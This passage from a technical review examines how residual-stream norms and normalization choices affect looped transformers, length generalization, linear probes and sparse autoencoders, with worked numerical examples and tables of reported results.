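| Last loop | Raw | 12 | 6 | 44 | 259 |
| Every loop | RMSNorm | 63,347 | 2,986 | 342,685 | 375,295 |
| Every loop | Raw | 42 | 8 | 150 | 390 |

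When the loss is applied only to the last loop, the mean norm is about 470 times larger with the RMSNorm readout than with the raw one. Over three seeds, the means were 5,674 with RMSNorm and 15 without, so the difference is not limited to one run. Perplexity was similar, at 5.40 with RMSNorm and 5.30 without.

Adding a loss at every loop made the RMSNorm model's norms much less even. The mean norm is 21 times the median, because a small fraction of tokens have norms above 100,000. Sharma and Vu don't break the norms down by position or say which tokens these are, so the heavy tail may or may not be related to position.

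They describe the raw-readout norms as tightly bounded, which is true in absolute terms because the norms are small. But when the loss is on the last loop only, the norms vary more relative to the typical token with the raw readout than with RMSNorm. The standard deviation is about 100% of the mean with the raw readout and 16% with RMSNorm, and the largest norm is 43 times the median instead of about twice. One possible reason is that, without normalization, a longer final vector produces larger differences between the scores of possible next tokens, so the model can use the norm to adjust how confident its predictions are.

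Other experiments support the explanation that the loss fails to control scale because the readout removes scale. The component along the state made up only about a hundred-millionth of the gradient's size with the RMSNorm readout, compared with several percent with the raw readout. When Sharma and Vu kept the RMSNorm readout but added a small penalty on the squared norm, the average final norms fell to between 17 and 27, and perplexity did not get worse. They also ran trained models while resetting each token's norm to its value after the first loop. This raised the loss of the RMSNorm models by at most 0.0005, so the accumulated growth in norm contributed almost nothing to their predictions.

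The growth did make additional loops less effective with an RMSNorm readout. In the 44M model with this readout and a loss at every loop, perplexity was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four. With a raw readout, it improved from 5.14 to 4.94. The stream had become so long that additional loops barely changed its direction, as in the pre-norm row of the large-write example. Most of each loop's update pointed along the existing stream. When Sharma and Vu ran the model for 30 loops, the part along the stream was about 17 times as large as the perpendicular part.

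These norms aren't predictions for ordinary transformers. The models are small, and Sharma and Vu deliberately left out the normalization between loops that some looped models use. An ordinary transformer also doesn't feed its final state back into its layers. The argument about the readout does carry over. They checked it on Ouro, a published looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, and found that multiplying its final state by factors from 0.1 to 10 left the loss essentially unchanged.

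### Drift at document boundaries

Even when pressure on the norm is weak for every token, its results can differ greatly between tokens. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* compares pre-norm and post-norm in a nine-layer model trained to imitate Qwen3-8B. One version of the training used all nine layers from the start, while the other started with three and added three more after each of two 50,000-step phases.

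When the model grew in this way, the root mean square of the pre-norm stream rose over training from 119 to 425 at document-boundary tokens, but only from 7.1 to 11.5 at ordinary tokens. With post-norm, it stayed below 2.5 at both kinds of token. This follows almost directly from the formula, since RMSNorm sets the length of the stream after every addition and only the gain can change it.

An average over all tokens would have hidden the difference. If 1% of the tokens were boundaries, the average at the end of training would be 15.6, which would look like a moderate increase in all tokens' norms.

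Placement made almost no difference to the loss when all layers were present from the start (2.7603 for pre-norm and 2.7607 for post-norm). When layers were added during training, post-norm reached a lower loss than pre-norm (2.7330 compared with 2.7658), which is about 3% lower perplexity. The last three layers of the grown pre-norm model contributed little, since skipping them raised the loss by only 0.02. Skipping any three-layer block of the grown post-norm model raised it by at least 2.38.

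The paper suggests that the drifting scale made it harder for new layers to learn. This is plausible, but the drift was concentrated at boundary tokens, and a large norm there doesn't by itself explain why the last layers did so little overall. The paper states that its measurements of scale are correlational. All the main comparisons use a single random seed.

### Normalizing attention outputs in longer texts

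Placement could also affect whether a model handles texts longer than those it was trained on. The main proposition of *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* is that attention outputs vary less between texts as length grows. The paper tests a LayerNorm placed directly after the attention average, in a model with one layer, one attention head, no residual connection and no other normalization.

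The model learned two tasks in which order doesn't matter. In maximum retrieval, every item has a priority and a class, and the model must return the class of the highest-priority item. In dictionary lookup, it receives a key and must return the matching value. Training sequences had up to 16 items. The table gives accuracy at several sequence lengths, averaged over 100 random seeds.

| Items | Maximum retrieval | With LayerNorm | Dictionary lookup | With LayerNorm |
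|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 256 | 93.7% | 94.8% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% | 71.7% |
| 4,096 | 44.2% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| 16,384 | 20.8% | 22.6% | 17.8% | 22.4% |

LayerNorm improved accuracy at every length beyond those used in training, and the large number of seeds makes this result reliable. But the gain never exceeded 6 percentage points, and accuracy still collapsed. Training on longer sequences helped far more. When the model trained on up to 256 items, its accuracy on dictionary lookup with 16,384 items was 77.8% without LayerNorm and 82.6% with it.

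The improvement is modest because LayerNorm stabilizes the overall variance but not the variance of individual features. The overall variance is the spread of the coordinates within one vector, which LayerNorm sets to 1 before applying the gain and bias. The variance of a feature is the spread of one coordinate across different sequences, and it still shrank with length when LayerNorm was present.

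A small calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose the attention output is a constant vector of norm 1, the same for every text, plus a perpendicular text-dependent part that has norm 1 at 16 items. If the text-dependent part shrinks with the square root of the number of items, its norm at 16,384 items is $1/32$. Rescaling the whole vector to norm 1 gives the text-dependent part a norm of 0.71 at 16 items but only 0.03 at 16,384, where nearly all of the vector's norm comes from the constant. Normalization could restore the text-dependent part completely only if the constant were zero.

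Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the placements directly in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, a revision of an October 2025 paper. Their main task was to predict all tokens that had not yet appeared in a sequence, with equal probability. They proved that a one-layer model with uniform attention can solve this task at any length, but that the guaranteed gap between the scores of correct and incorrect tokens shrinks in proportion to $1/s$, where $s$ is the number of tokens.

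Normalization can undo this shrinkage, as they argue, but only in part. Suppose attention averages $s$ orthogonal unit vectors. Each contributes $1/s$ to the average, which has norm $1/\sqrt s$. Rescaling the average to length 1 raises each contribution to $1/\sqrt s$. Going from 4 to 400 tokens then weakens each contribution tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

By this argument, peri-norm is also better than post-norm. Post-norm rescales the sum of the attention output and the token's own vector. If that vector also has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, it dominates the sum at 400 tokens, and each contribution stays at about $1/400$. Peri-norm rescales the attention output before the addition, so each contribution becomes $1/20$. A post-norm model can compensate by learning much larger attention outputs.

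The experiments mostly fit this ordering. On the missing-token task with nine possible tokens, models with post-norm or peri-norm worked at longer lengths after training on sequences of at least three tokens, and peri-norm worked reliably after training on only two. Normalizing the attention output also improved accuracy on maximum retrieval, a task also used in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, especially at greater lengths.

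Zsámboki and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages. On strings of correctly nested brackets, peri-norm generally performed best and pre-norm worst. On two languages made of zeros and ones, the placements performed similarly, except that peri-norm had an advantage on one language up to a length of 460 tokens, after training on strings of up to 100.

Each placement was tested with many randomly chosen training settings, so a lucky choice of settings is unlikely to explain the ranking. However, every result comes from the checkpoint that did best on the longer validation sequences, which probably makes all the placements look better than they would if checkpoints were chosen without long sequences. Like the LayerNorm experiments, these tests use very small models and artificial tasks. They support normalizing attention outputs as a partial remedy for dilution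 over long sequences, but they don't show that a large norm at late positions caused the original failures.

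## Choosing raw or normalized activations for a probe

Someone who trains a probe has to decide whether it should read the residual stream as it is or after a normalization. Take a probe whose weight vector $w$ has length 1. Its score on a raw activation is

$$w\cdot x + c = \lVert x\rVert\cos\theta + c$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $x$. With $\tau=-c$ as the threshold, the probe accepts a token when $\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta > \tau$, so the cosine has to exceed $\tau/\lVert x\rVert$.

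Suppose the threshold is 10 and a token's cosine is 0.15. At norm 50 the token scores 7.5, which is below the threshold. At norm 100 it scores 15 and passes, because the required cosine has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, even though the next block of a pre-norm model receives the same input in both cases. A threshold of zero would avoid the problem, since the outcome would then depend only on the sign of the cosine.

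How much the required cosine varies depends on the model. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the norm averages 50. If the norm's coefficient of variation is 12.5%, as over generated tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the required cosine ranges from about 0.18 to 0.23 for tokens within one standard deviation of the average norm. If it is 52.7%, as at the last prompt token in Gemma-2-9B-it, the range is about 0.13 to 0.42. The first token can be even more extreme. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues measured a first-token norm of about 594, nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 20 and around 14 times the norm in the middle of a text. The required cosine is then only 0.017, about the size typical of two random directions in that model's 3,072 dimensions. Because the first token is always BOS, the probe gives it the same label in every text.

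### Rankings, maxima and probabilities

A change in norm can make a probe's threshold inaccurate without affecting how well the probe ranks tokens. Suppose tokens with the property have a cosine of 0.15, tokens without it have a cosine of 0.08, and the norm is 50 early in a text and 100 late.

| Token | Score at norm 50 | Score at norm 100 |
|---|---|---|
| With the property | 7.5 | 15 |
| Without the property | 4 | 8 |

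At either position, the token with the property scores higher. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, and it is 100% at each position. But a threshold of 5.75, halfway between the early scores, accepts both late tokens. No other threshold works for all four tokens either, because the late negative outscores the early positive. The AUC over the pooled scores is 75%. (The ranking within a position is only safe if all norms there change by the same factor. Differences between texts can reorder the scores.)

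Many monitoring probes score every token and flag a text if the highest score exceeds a threshold. This favors long vectors, and in the example the late negative determines the maximum. More tokens also make a false positive more likely, even if the norm is constant. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which describes a detector for malicious instructions hidden in documents, calculates this effect for scores computed over windows of text. If each of $N$ independent windows has a false-positive rate of $p$, the document has a rate of $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 1\%$ and the 402 windows of a 2,000-word document, this is 98%. Keeping the document's rate at 5% would require a rate of about 0.013% per window. In the paper's experiments, false positives at a fixed threshold rose with document length while the AUC stayed high. A growing norm could produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't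 identify the cause.

If the scores are averaged, BOS affects the result more in short texts than in long ones. For example, if BOS has a norm of 594 and a cosine of 0.05 with the probe, its score is about 30, which adds 1.5 to the average in a 20-token text but only 0.015 in a 2,000-token text.

An attention probe computes a value and a weighting score for each token, and the token's weight depends exponentially on the weighting score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found attention probes among the best performers, along with plain averaging. On raw activations, a token's norm affects both its weight and its value. If doubling the norm raises a token's weighting score from 3 to 6, the token gets about 20 times as much weight before the weights are scaled to sum to one, and its value also doubles. The probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which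 predicts whether a reasoning model has settled on an answer, applies layer normalization to each hidden state before computing the weights. It also pools only over the most recent sentences, to avoid a position bias from mixing early and late reasoning steps.

Changes in norm disturb a probe's probabilities more easily than its rankings. A logistic probe turns a score of 2 into a probability of 88% and a score of 4 into 98%. If the probe's constant term is zero, doubling the activation's norm doubles the score, which makes the probability more extreme without any new evidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that when a probe for whether a model's answer is correct was applied to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, its ranking transferred but its probability scale did not. The main experiments were on factual questions, so the failure may be due to the change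 in subject, a change in norm, or both.

### What a linear probe can absorb

Normalizing the input matters only if the probe couldn't have learned to do the same thing itself. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, work this out for a probe that compares pairs of words. The argument carries over to an ordinary linear probe. Let the probe have weights $v$ and constant $c$, and let $g$ and $b$ be the gain and bias of the LayerNorm. Ignoring $\epsilon$,

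$$v\cdot\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)+c=\frac{\tilde w\cdot x}{\sigma(x)}+\tilde c,\qquad \tilde w=P(g\odot v),\qquad \tilde c=c+v\cdot b$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $P$ is the fixed matrix that subtracts the mean. A probe on raw activations can include the gain and the mean subtraction in its weights and the bias in its constant, but not the division by $\sigma(x)$, because $\sigma(x)$ differs from token to token.

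The normalized probe classifies a token as positive when $\tilde w\cdot x > -\tilde c\,\sigma(x)$, which follows from multiplying its decision rule by $\sigma(x)$. It is therefore a raw probe whose threshold grows in proportion to the token's scale, $\sigma(x)$. In the opening example, the threshold is 10 at norm 50 and 20 at norm 100, and the token with a cosine of 0.15 falls below it at both norms.

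Scaling each vector to unit length is the same as applying RMSNorm without a gain, apart from the constant factor $\sqrt d$. A linear probe can therefore represent the same classifiers on unit-length vectors as on the input to an RMSNorm model's next block, provided that no gain is zero. A zero gain removes a coordinate from the block's input, and the probe can't recover it. This is desirable if the aim is to find out what information the block receives. Using the attention gain or the MLP gain also makes no difference to an unregularized linear probe, although the two blocks take their input from the residual stream at different points.

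Z-scoring standardizes each coordinate with the mean and standard deviation of the training set. These statistics are the same for every token, so z-scoring doesn't remove a token's own scale, as per-token normalization does. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which uses probes to detect unsupported statements, shows that its z-scoring, its projection onto the main directions of variation and its classifier combine into a single weight vector and constant applied to the raw state. *LLM Microscope* (2025) compared classifiers of answer correctness with and without z-scored inputs and found virtually identical performance. The paper suggests that the classifier is insensitive to the absolute magnitude of the features. But a linear classifier can absorb z-scoring into its weights and constant, so similar performance is expected whether or not a token's norm matters, and the result is little evidence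 about sensitivity to that norm.

#### Regularization and outliers

Z-scoring activations doesn't change which linear probes are possible, but it can change which one a regularized fit selects. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) z-scores its activations because it fits its probes with an L2 penalty, which grows with the square of each weight. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 1 to affect the score equally, so its penalty is a hundred times larger. The paper saves the scaling statistics with each probe and applies the same ones to new datasets.

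The L2 penalty on the probe's weights can also distort a comparison between raw and unit-length inputs. If the raw norm is about 50, the unit-length probe needs weights 50 times as large to produce the same outputs, which makes its penalty 2,500 times as large. Multiplying all unit-length vectors by the typical raw norm, or tuning the penalty separately for each input type, makes the comparison fair.

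Outliers distort z-scoring. Suppose one coordinate equals 300 at the first token of every 100-token prompt and has a standard deviation of 0.2 around zero elsewhere. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 30, so z-scoring shrinks its standard deviation at the other tokens to less than 0.01, and a regularized probe will hardly use the coordinate. It's better to exclude the first token when computing the mean and standard deviation.

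#### A partial substitute for normalization

A raw probe can sometimes make its decisions independent of scale in another way. Suppose that every token vector has a cosine of 0.8 with some shared direction $m$, for example because all vectors contain the same large average component. In the earlier example, replace $w$ with $w-0.144\,m$ and set the constant to zero. The score becomes

$$\lVert x\rVert(\cos\theta-0.115)$$

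At norm 50, tokens with and without the property score 1.75 and $-1.75$. At norm 100, they score 3.5 and $-3.5$. The shared component acts as a measure of the norm, and the probe separates the two kinds of token at both values.

But training produces this solution only if it fits the data better than the alternatives. If all the training vectors have norm 50, using the constant to subtract 5.75 works just as well, and many implementations of logistic regression don't penalize the constant. Both probes would have the same training accuracy, but the one that relies on the constant would fail at norm 100.

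### The choice of input

| Input | What it removes | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stream | Nothing | The norm may carry the property, or training and use cover the same positions | The effective threshold changes with the norm |
| Unit length | Each token's norm | The property depends on direction and norms may change | Offsets dilute the property |
| The model's normalized read | Each token's scale; the mean too with LayerNorm | The aim is to learn what a particular block receives | Using the wrong gain, or the stream at the wrong point |
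| Standardized by position | The average trend over positions | A known trend or offset runs through the text | Removing real content that varies with position |

A positional offset at right angles to a probe's weights leaves the raw score unchanged but reduces the unit-length score, as in the example with components 3, 4 and 12. If the model's own normalization has the same effect, the reduced score correctly describes what the next block receives. A researcher who only wants to know whether the text is in French may prefer the raw score.

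If the offsets occupy only a few directions and the training set covers positions where they vary, a raw probe can learn weights orthogonal to them. This works less well when the probed property lies partly along those directions. Training can't correct for scale in this way.

Standardizing by position removes offsets explicitly. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits each hidden vector into a global average, an average for its position, an average for its text, and a remainder. Subtracting the first two leaves the part that depends on the text. One can then divide by a typical length for the position:

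$$\tilde x_{n,i}=\frac{x_{n,i}-\bar x_i}{s_i}$$

Here $\bar x_i$ is the average vector at position $i$ over many texts, and $s_i$ is the median length of $x_{n,i}-\bar x_i$ over the same texts. Because all vectors at a position are scaled by the same $s_i$, one that is unusually long for its position stays unusually long. Scaling each vector to unit length would erase that difference.

Per-position averages depend on the dataset. If the training articles begin with titles and the deployed model sees source code, the averages at the first positions will be wrong. Estimating a separate average for every position is also impractical for long contexts, though averages over logarithmically spaced windows, like those Xiang used, need far fewer texts.

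*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) standardizes within each response instead. For every coordinate, it subtracts the average over the response's tokens and divides by the standard deviation. This removes the response's baseline, so a probe may lose properties that stay constant throughout the response, such as its language. The calculation also requires the finished response, so it can't be used to monitor text as the model generates it. Because all tokens in a response share the same divisors, the method doesn't remove a rise in norm within the response.

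The software may already have normalized some of the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) checked the hidden states that Hugging Face's library returns for Qwen2 and Llama models. The state after every layer except the last is the raw residual stream, but the state returned for the last layer has already passed through the final RMSNorm. Someone who compares probes across all layers would therefore switch from raw to normalized inputs at the last layer without noticing.

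### Two direct comparisons

Aparin and Gaintseva compared probes trained on raw activations, on activations scaled to unit length, and on the norm alone, in the seven models whose norms they had measured. The datasets cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments). The table gives the accuracy for one Llama model and for Gemma.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: raw | Unit length | Norm only | Gemma-2-9B-it: raw | Unit length | Norm only |
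|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% |
| SST-2 | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |
| CivilComments | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% |

For these properties, removing the norm barely changes probe performance. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, raw probes beat normalized probes by an average of 0.04 percentage points, and the two never differ by more than 0.9 points. Norm-only probes average 52% and never exceed 58%.

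The tie is less surprising in Llama and Qwen than in Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva took their steering directions from the last token of each prompt, where the norm varies little in the Llama and Qwen models. If the probes used the same tokens, as seems likely, scaling to unit length did little more than multiply their inputs by a common factor. In Gemma, the norm at that token varies much more, yet the two kinds of probe still performed about equally well. The Gemma result is therefore better evidence that a raw probe can work despite varying norms when its training data contain them. It doesn't show why the raw probe works, but either a threshold near zero or a shared component would be enough.

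Vigneaux and colleagues made a similar comparison for syntax in GPT-2. A structural probe maps each word's vector into 64 dimensions, so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. It then reconstructs the tree by connecting nearby words, and its score is the proportion of the tree's connections it recovers.

Separate probes were fitted to the raw residual stream and its layer-normalized version after every attention and MLP write. The best raw probe recovered 77.55% of the connections, and the best normalized probe 77.41%. Averaged over all locations in the network, the normalized probes scored 0.5 percentage points lower. The difference exceeded 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest locations, where the raw norms grow sharply.

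The difference between the two best probes is about 47 of the 33,686 connections in the development set. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Their score also doesn't depend on the overall scale of a sentence's vectors, because doubling them all doubles the distances between words and leaves the reconstructed tree unchanged. Only differences in norm between words of the same sentence can matter, and a slow trend over thousands of tokens would produce very little variation within a sentence.

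### Training at early positions and testing at late ones

Neither comparison uses separate token positions for training and testing. If the training set already covers the range of norms in the test set, the probe can learn a suitable threshold or learn to use a shared component. Fitting a probe on the first hundred tokens of a text and applying it to the ten-thousandth is harder. Raw and unit-length probes could perform equally well when the training set covers the test norms, yet differ greatly in this harder case.

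No published study appears to train both kinds of probe at early positions and test them at late ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts can fail on long ones, but it didn't isolate the norm as a cause. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) comes closer to separating length from content. It studies how prompts that improve a model's performance on a task change its internal vectors, using padding of the same length as a placebo. The padding alone changed the geometry of the residual stream and made probes transfer less well.

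The paper also describes the form of the change, which helps predict which probes would fail. Early in the network, most of the change was a shift in the average vector. Adding the same vector $a$ to every example changes every raw score by $w\cdot a$, so the ranking stays the same and shifting the threshold by that amount corrects it. In later blocks, the part of the change that differed between examples spread over many directions. Such a change can reorder the scores, which neither a new threshold nor scaling to unit length will generally fix.

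Padding also lowered the model's performance on the task, so some of the probe's errors may reflect information that the model no longer represented well. The paper's result concerns the whole change in the vectors, not just their length. It is a reason to test probes at the positions where they will be used, but it doesn't show whether raw or normalized inputs work better.

### Properties that the norm may carry

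For truthfulness, sentiment, toxicity and similar properties, normalizing activations to unit length seems the better default when norms may change after training. It lowered performance by less than a percentage point in each of Aparin and Gaintseva's comparisons, and the probe's threshold still works if activations change only in scale. Other properties may depend on the norm. For example, normalizing would remove a useful signal for detecting document boundaries in a model where boundary tokens have 37 times the norm of ordinary ones.

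The confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium make a prediction less certain by increasing the residual stream's norm before the final normalization, so the raw norm there may indicate how certain the model is. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) includes the norm of every attention and MLP write among its signals of whether an answer is correct. Scaling the stream to unit length would hide these write norms as well as the stream's own norm.

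*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) argues against treating the norm as a measure of confidence. It finds that typical norms depend heavily on the architecture, being large in Gemma and small in Llama, and concludes that they can't be compared directly across models. This is a good reason not to use one norm threshold for several models, but it doesn't show whether longer vectors within a single model accompany more or less certain predictions.

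The norm also matters if the probe's direction will later serve for steering. Aparin and Gaintseva derive how much of a unit-length direction one must add to a vector of norm $r$ to change its cosine with that direction from $\kappa$ to $\gamma$:

$$\alpha=r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}-\kappa\right)$$

When steering adds a multiple of a probe's direction to an activation, the amount needed to get from a given starting angle to a given cosine with that direction is proportional to the activation's norm $r$. If the activation starts at a right angle to the direction, reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes an addition of length about 29 when $r$ is 50 and about 58 when $r$ is 100. A probe trained on unit-length vectors can supply the direction, but choosing how much to add still requires the raw norm.

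When it's unclear whether the norm carries information about the property, a probe can take the unit-length vector and the logarithm of the norm as separate inputs. The norm then has its own weight and no longer multiplies every other feature. If removing the norm input lowers accuracy, the norm carries something useful, though possibly only the token's position. For example, if toxic passages tend to come late in the training texts and the norm rises with position, the norm will predict toxicity even if it has no direct connection to it. Comparing toxic and harmless tokens within a narrow range of positions would show whether the norm adds anything beyond position.

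## Choosing how to scale activations for a sparse autoencoder

An SAE depends on the raw norm more than a linear probe does, because it has to reproduce each vector's length as well as its direction. Unlike the basic version, a common form subtracts the decoder's bias before encoding:

$$f=\phi\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(f)$$

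The function $\phi$ can be ReLU, JumpReLU (which sets everything below a learned threshold to zero), or TopK (which keeps only the $k$ largest values). The penalty $S(f)$ is the sum of the activations or the number of active latents, and TopK doesn't need a penalty. The columns of $W_d$ usually have length 1, so a latent's activation is the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction.

### Two effects of the raw norm

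Squared error gives long vectors more weight in training. A 10% reconstruction error has length 5 for a vector of norm 50 and length 10 for a vector of norm 100, so the two tokens add 25 and 100 to the loss. If the relative error were the same for every token, a first token with 14 times the ordinary norm, as in Llama-3.2-3B, would account for about two thirds of the loss in a 100-token text. In practice, an SAE can reproduce the BOS vector with very few latents because that vector doesn't vary. Long vectors whose content varies are harder to reproduce.

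The norm also affects which latents are active, just as it affects which tokens pass a probe's threshold. Suppose an SAE has 65,536 latents with encoder weights of length 1, and each needs a score above 2.5 to activate. The required cosine is then 0.05 at norm 50 and 0.025 at norm 100. If the latents' directions were random in a 4,096-dimensional stream, about 45 of them would activate by chance at norm 50 and about 3,600 at norm 100. Training prevents most of these accidental activations, but the learned thresholds have to work for both norms.

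A fixed threshold on the raw scale tends to give the lowest loss. If a latent's direction is at right angles to the others, leaving it out adds the square of its activation to the error. If the loss also includes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, including the latent lowers the loss only when its activation exceeds $\sqrt\lambda$. In a vector twice as long, a component can be half as large relative to the whole and still exceed this threshold. Longer vectors therefore tend to get more latents and a smaller relative error.

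### One scale for the dataset or one for each token

Lieberum and colleagues trained their Gemma 2 SAEs on activations divided by one number per site, chosen so that the average squared norm was 1. This let them use the same training settings across layers whose raw norms differ greatly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, from OpenAI, instead subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates and scales the vector to unit length before encoding it and computing the error.

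The table compares the two methods on a dataset in which half the tokens have norm 50 and half have norm 100.

| Scaling | Lengths after scaling | Loss from a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 and 100 | 25 and 100 |
| One number for the dataset | 0.63 and 1.26 | 0.004 and 0.016 |
| Unit length for each token | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 0.01 |

Scaling all activations by a single number leaves the ratio between token norms unchanged, so the longer vector still counts four times as much. If the norm rose along a text, later tokens would still have more weight and more active latents.

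Outliers also distort the average squared norm used for scaling. In 100-token texts whose first token has 14 times the ordinary norm, including that token roughly triples the average. Scaling then shrinks the other tokens' squared errors to about a third, so the same $\lambda$ acts on them as if it were three times as strong. Lieberum and colleagues avoided much of this problem by excluding the BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. For the instruction-tuned model, they also excluded the tokens in the fixed prefix before the user's message, which have much larger norms.

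Scaling each activation to unit length gives every token the same weight. The OpenAI paper suggests that one of its main effects is to reduce the importance of the first position. The result also matches the next block's input in a pre-norm model, apart from the gain and $\epsilon$, so this scaling seems the better choice for studying the information that blocks receive. But as with a probe, positional offsets still dilute the other features, and the scaling discards any information in the norm. Scaling the whole dataset by a single number preserves that information. Someone who chooses this method should exclude the outliers and check the error at each position separately.

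### Restoring the original scale

An SAE's reconstruction must return to the original scale before it replaces a vector in the model. If the whole dataset was divided by one number $s$, this requires only storing $s$ or building it into the SAE. Multiplying a JumpReLU SAE's thresholds and both biases by $s$, without changing the weight matrices, lets it accept raw activations and return reconstructions at the original scale. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled their trained SAEs so that users don't have to normalize activations.

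Per-token scaling requires two numbers for every token, the mean $m$ that was subtracted and the length $r$ that remained. If $\hat u$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the unit-length vector, the raw reconstruction is

$$\hat x=r\,\hat u+m\,(1,1,\dots,1)$$

Using an average norm instead of each token's own could cause large errors. In the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, it would restore the first token to less than a tenth of its correct norm. Steering with a latent also requires $r$, as does steering with a probe's direction.

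Even with the right $r$, the reconstruction's norm can be too small. This happens when training penalizes the sum of activations, because shrinking every activation slightly reduces the penalty. To test whether this matters, one can keep the original vector's direction and change only its norm to match the SAE's output. In GPT-2 Small, this substitution produced almost no KL divergence in the next-token predictions. The full reconstruction produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as a random vector at the same distance from the original. Correcting the reconstruction's norm made the divergence slightly larger.

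This control shows that those reconstructions changed the predictions so much mainly because of errors in direction, not shrinkage. The control changed only the output of a trained SAE, so large differences in norm during training may still have affected which directions the SAE learned.

### Scoring latents by cosine

Naihin and Stambler (June 2026) left the input and the reconstruction target at their raw scale and changed how the encoder scores each latent. With $x_c=x-b_d$ and encoder weights $w_i$ of length 1, their score is

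$$s_i=e^{b}\,\lVert x_c\rVert^{a}\cos(x_c,w_i)+b_{e,i}$$

The exponent $a$ controls how strongly the norm affects the first term, and $b$ sets the overall scale. At $a=1$, the first term is the usual inner product up to a constant factor, so doubling the norm doubles it. At $a=0$, it depends on the cosine but not the norm. At $a=0.26$, doubling the norm raises it by about 20%.

The scale factor is necessary because the decoder must still produce vectors of the original length. With plain cosines, activations can't exceed about 1, while the vectors at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B had a norm of about 407. In a short training run at that layer, plain cosines explained less than 1% of the variance, and 97% of latents stopped activating. Adding a fixed scale raised the explained variance to 45%, but 76% of latents still stopped activating. A learned exponent solved the problem by passing some of the norm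 to the decoder.

Naihin and Stambler trained one version with a single exponent for all latents and another with $a_i=a_{\text{base}}+\delta_i$, which let each latent deviate from a common value. The common value matters because, when each latent had a separate exponent, the exponents of a few latents rose early and those latents filled most of the places on long vectors, leaving 83% of the dictionary inactive at layer 27.

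At layer 18, the single exponent settled at 0.26 and the separate ones averaged 0.08. None exceeded 0.5 at any layer. The exponent started at zero, so training raised it, although Naihin and Stambler describe training as driving it toward zero. At layer 27, the average of the separate exponents rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, and longer training might raise it further. Starting some runs at $a=1$ would better test whether training moves the exponent toward cosine. Naihin and Stambler leave an initialization sweep to future work.

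#### How the score affects selection

Most of their SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. With an average of two latents per token, it keeps four activations in a batch of two tokens. Suppose one token has norm 50 and its highest cosines are 0.6 and 0.5, while the other has norm 200 and its highest cosines are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.16.

| Score | Norm-50 token | Norm-200 token | Places for each |
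|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product ($a=1$) | 30, 25 | 80, 60, 40, 32 | 0 and 4 |
| Learned exponent ($a=0.26$) | 1.66, 1.38 | 1.59, 1.19, 0.79, 0.63 | 2 and 2 |
| Cosine ($a=0$) | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.16 | 2 and 2 |

Ranking by inner product gives all four places to the long vector, although the short one matches its latents better. Ordinary TopK avoids this because it selects latents for each token separately. Apart from the effect of the encoder's bias, a token's norm then multiplies all its scores equally and can't change their order.

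If competition between tokens were the only problem, TopK would remove the advantage of cosine scoring. To test this, Naihin and Stambler compared three selection rules after 50 million training tokens. Like TopK, AbsTopK selects latents separately for each token, but it ranks them by absolute value. The table gives the accuracy of a probe that uses only the best latent for each task.

| Selection | Inner product | Inner product, encoder weights of length 1 | Cosine with learned exponent |
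|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 53.0% | Not tested | 64.8% |
| TopK | 73.1% | 64.5% | 80.2% |
| AbsTopK | 69.0% | 66.8% | 82.7% |

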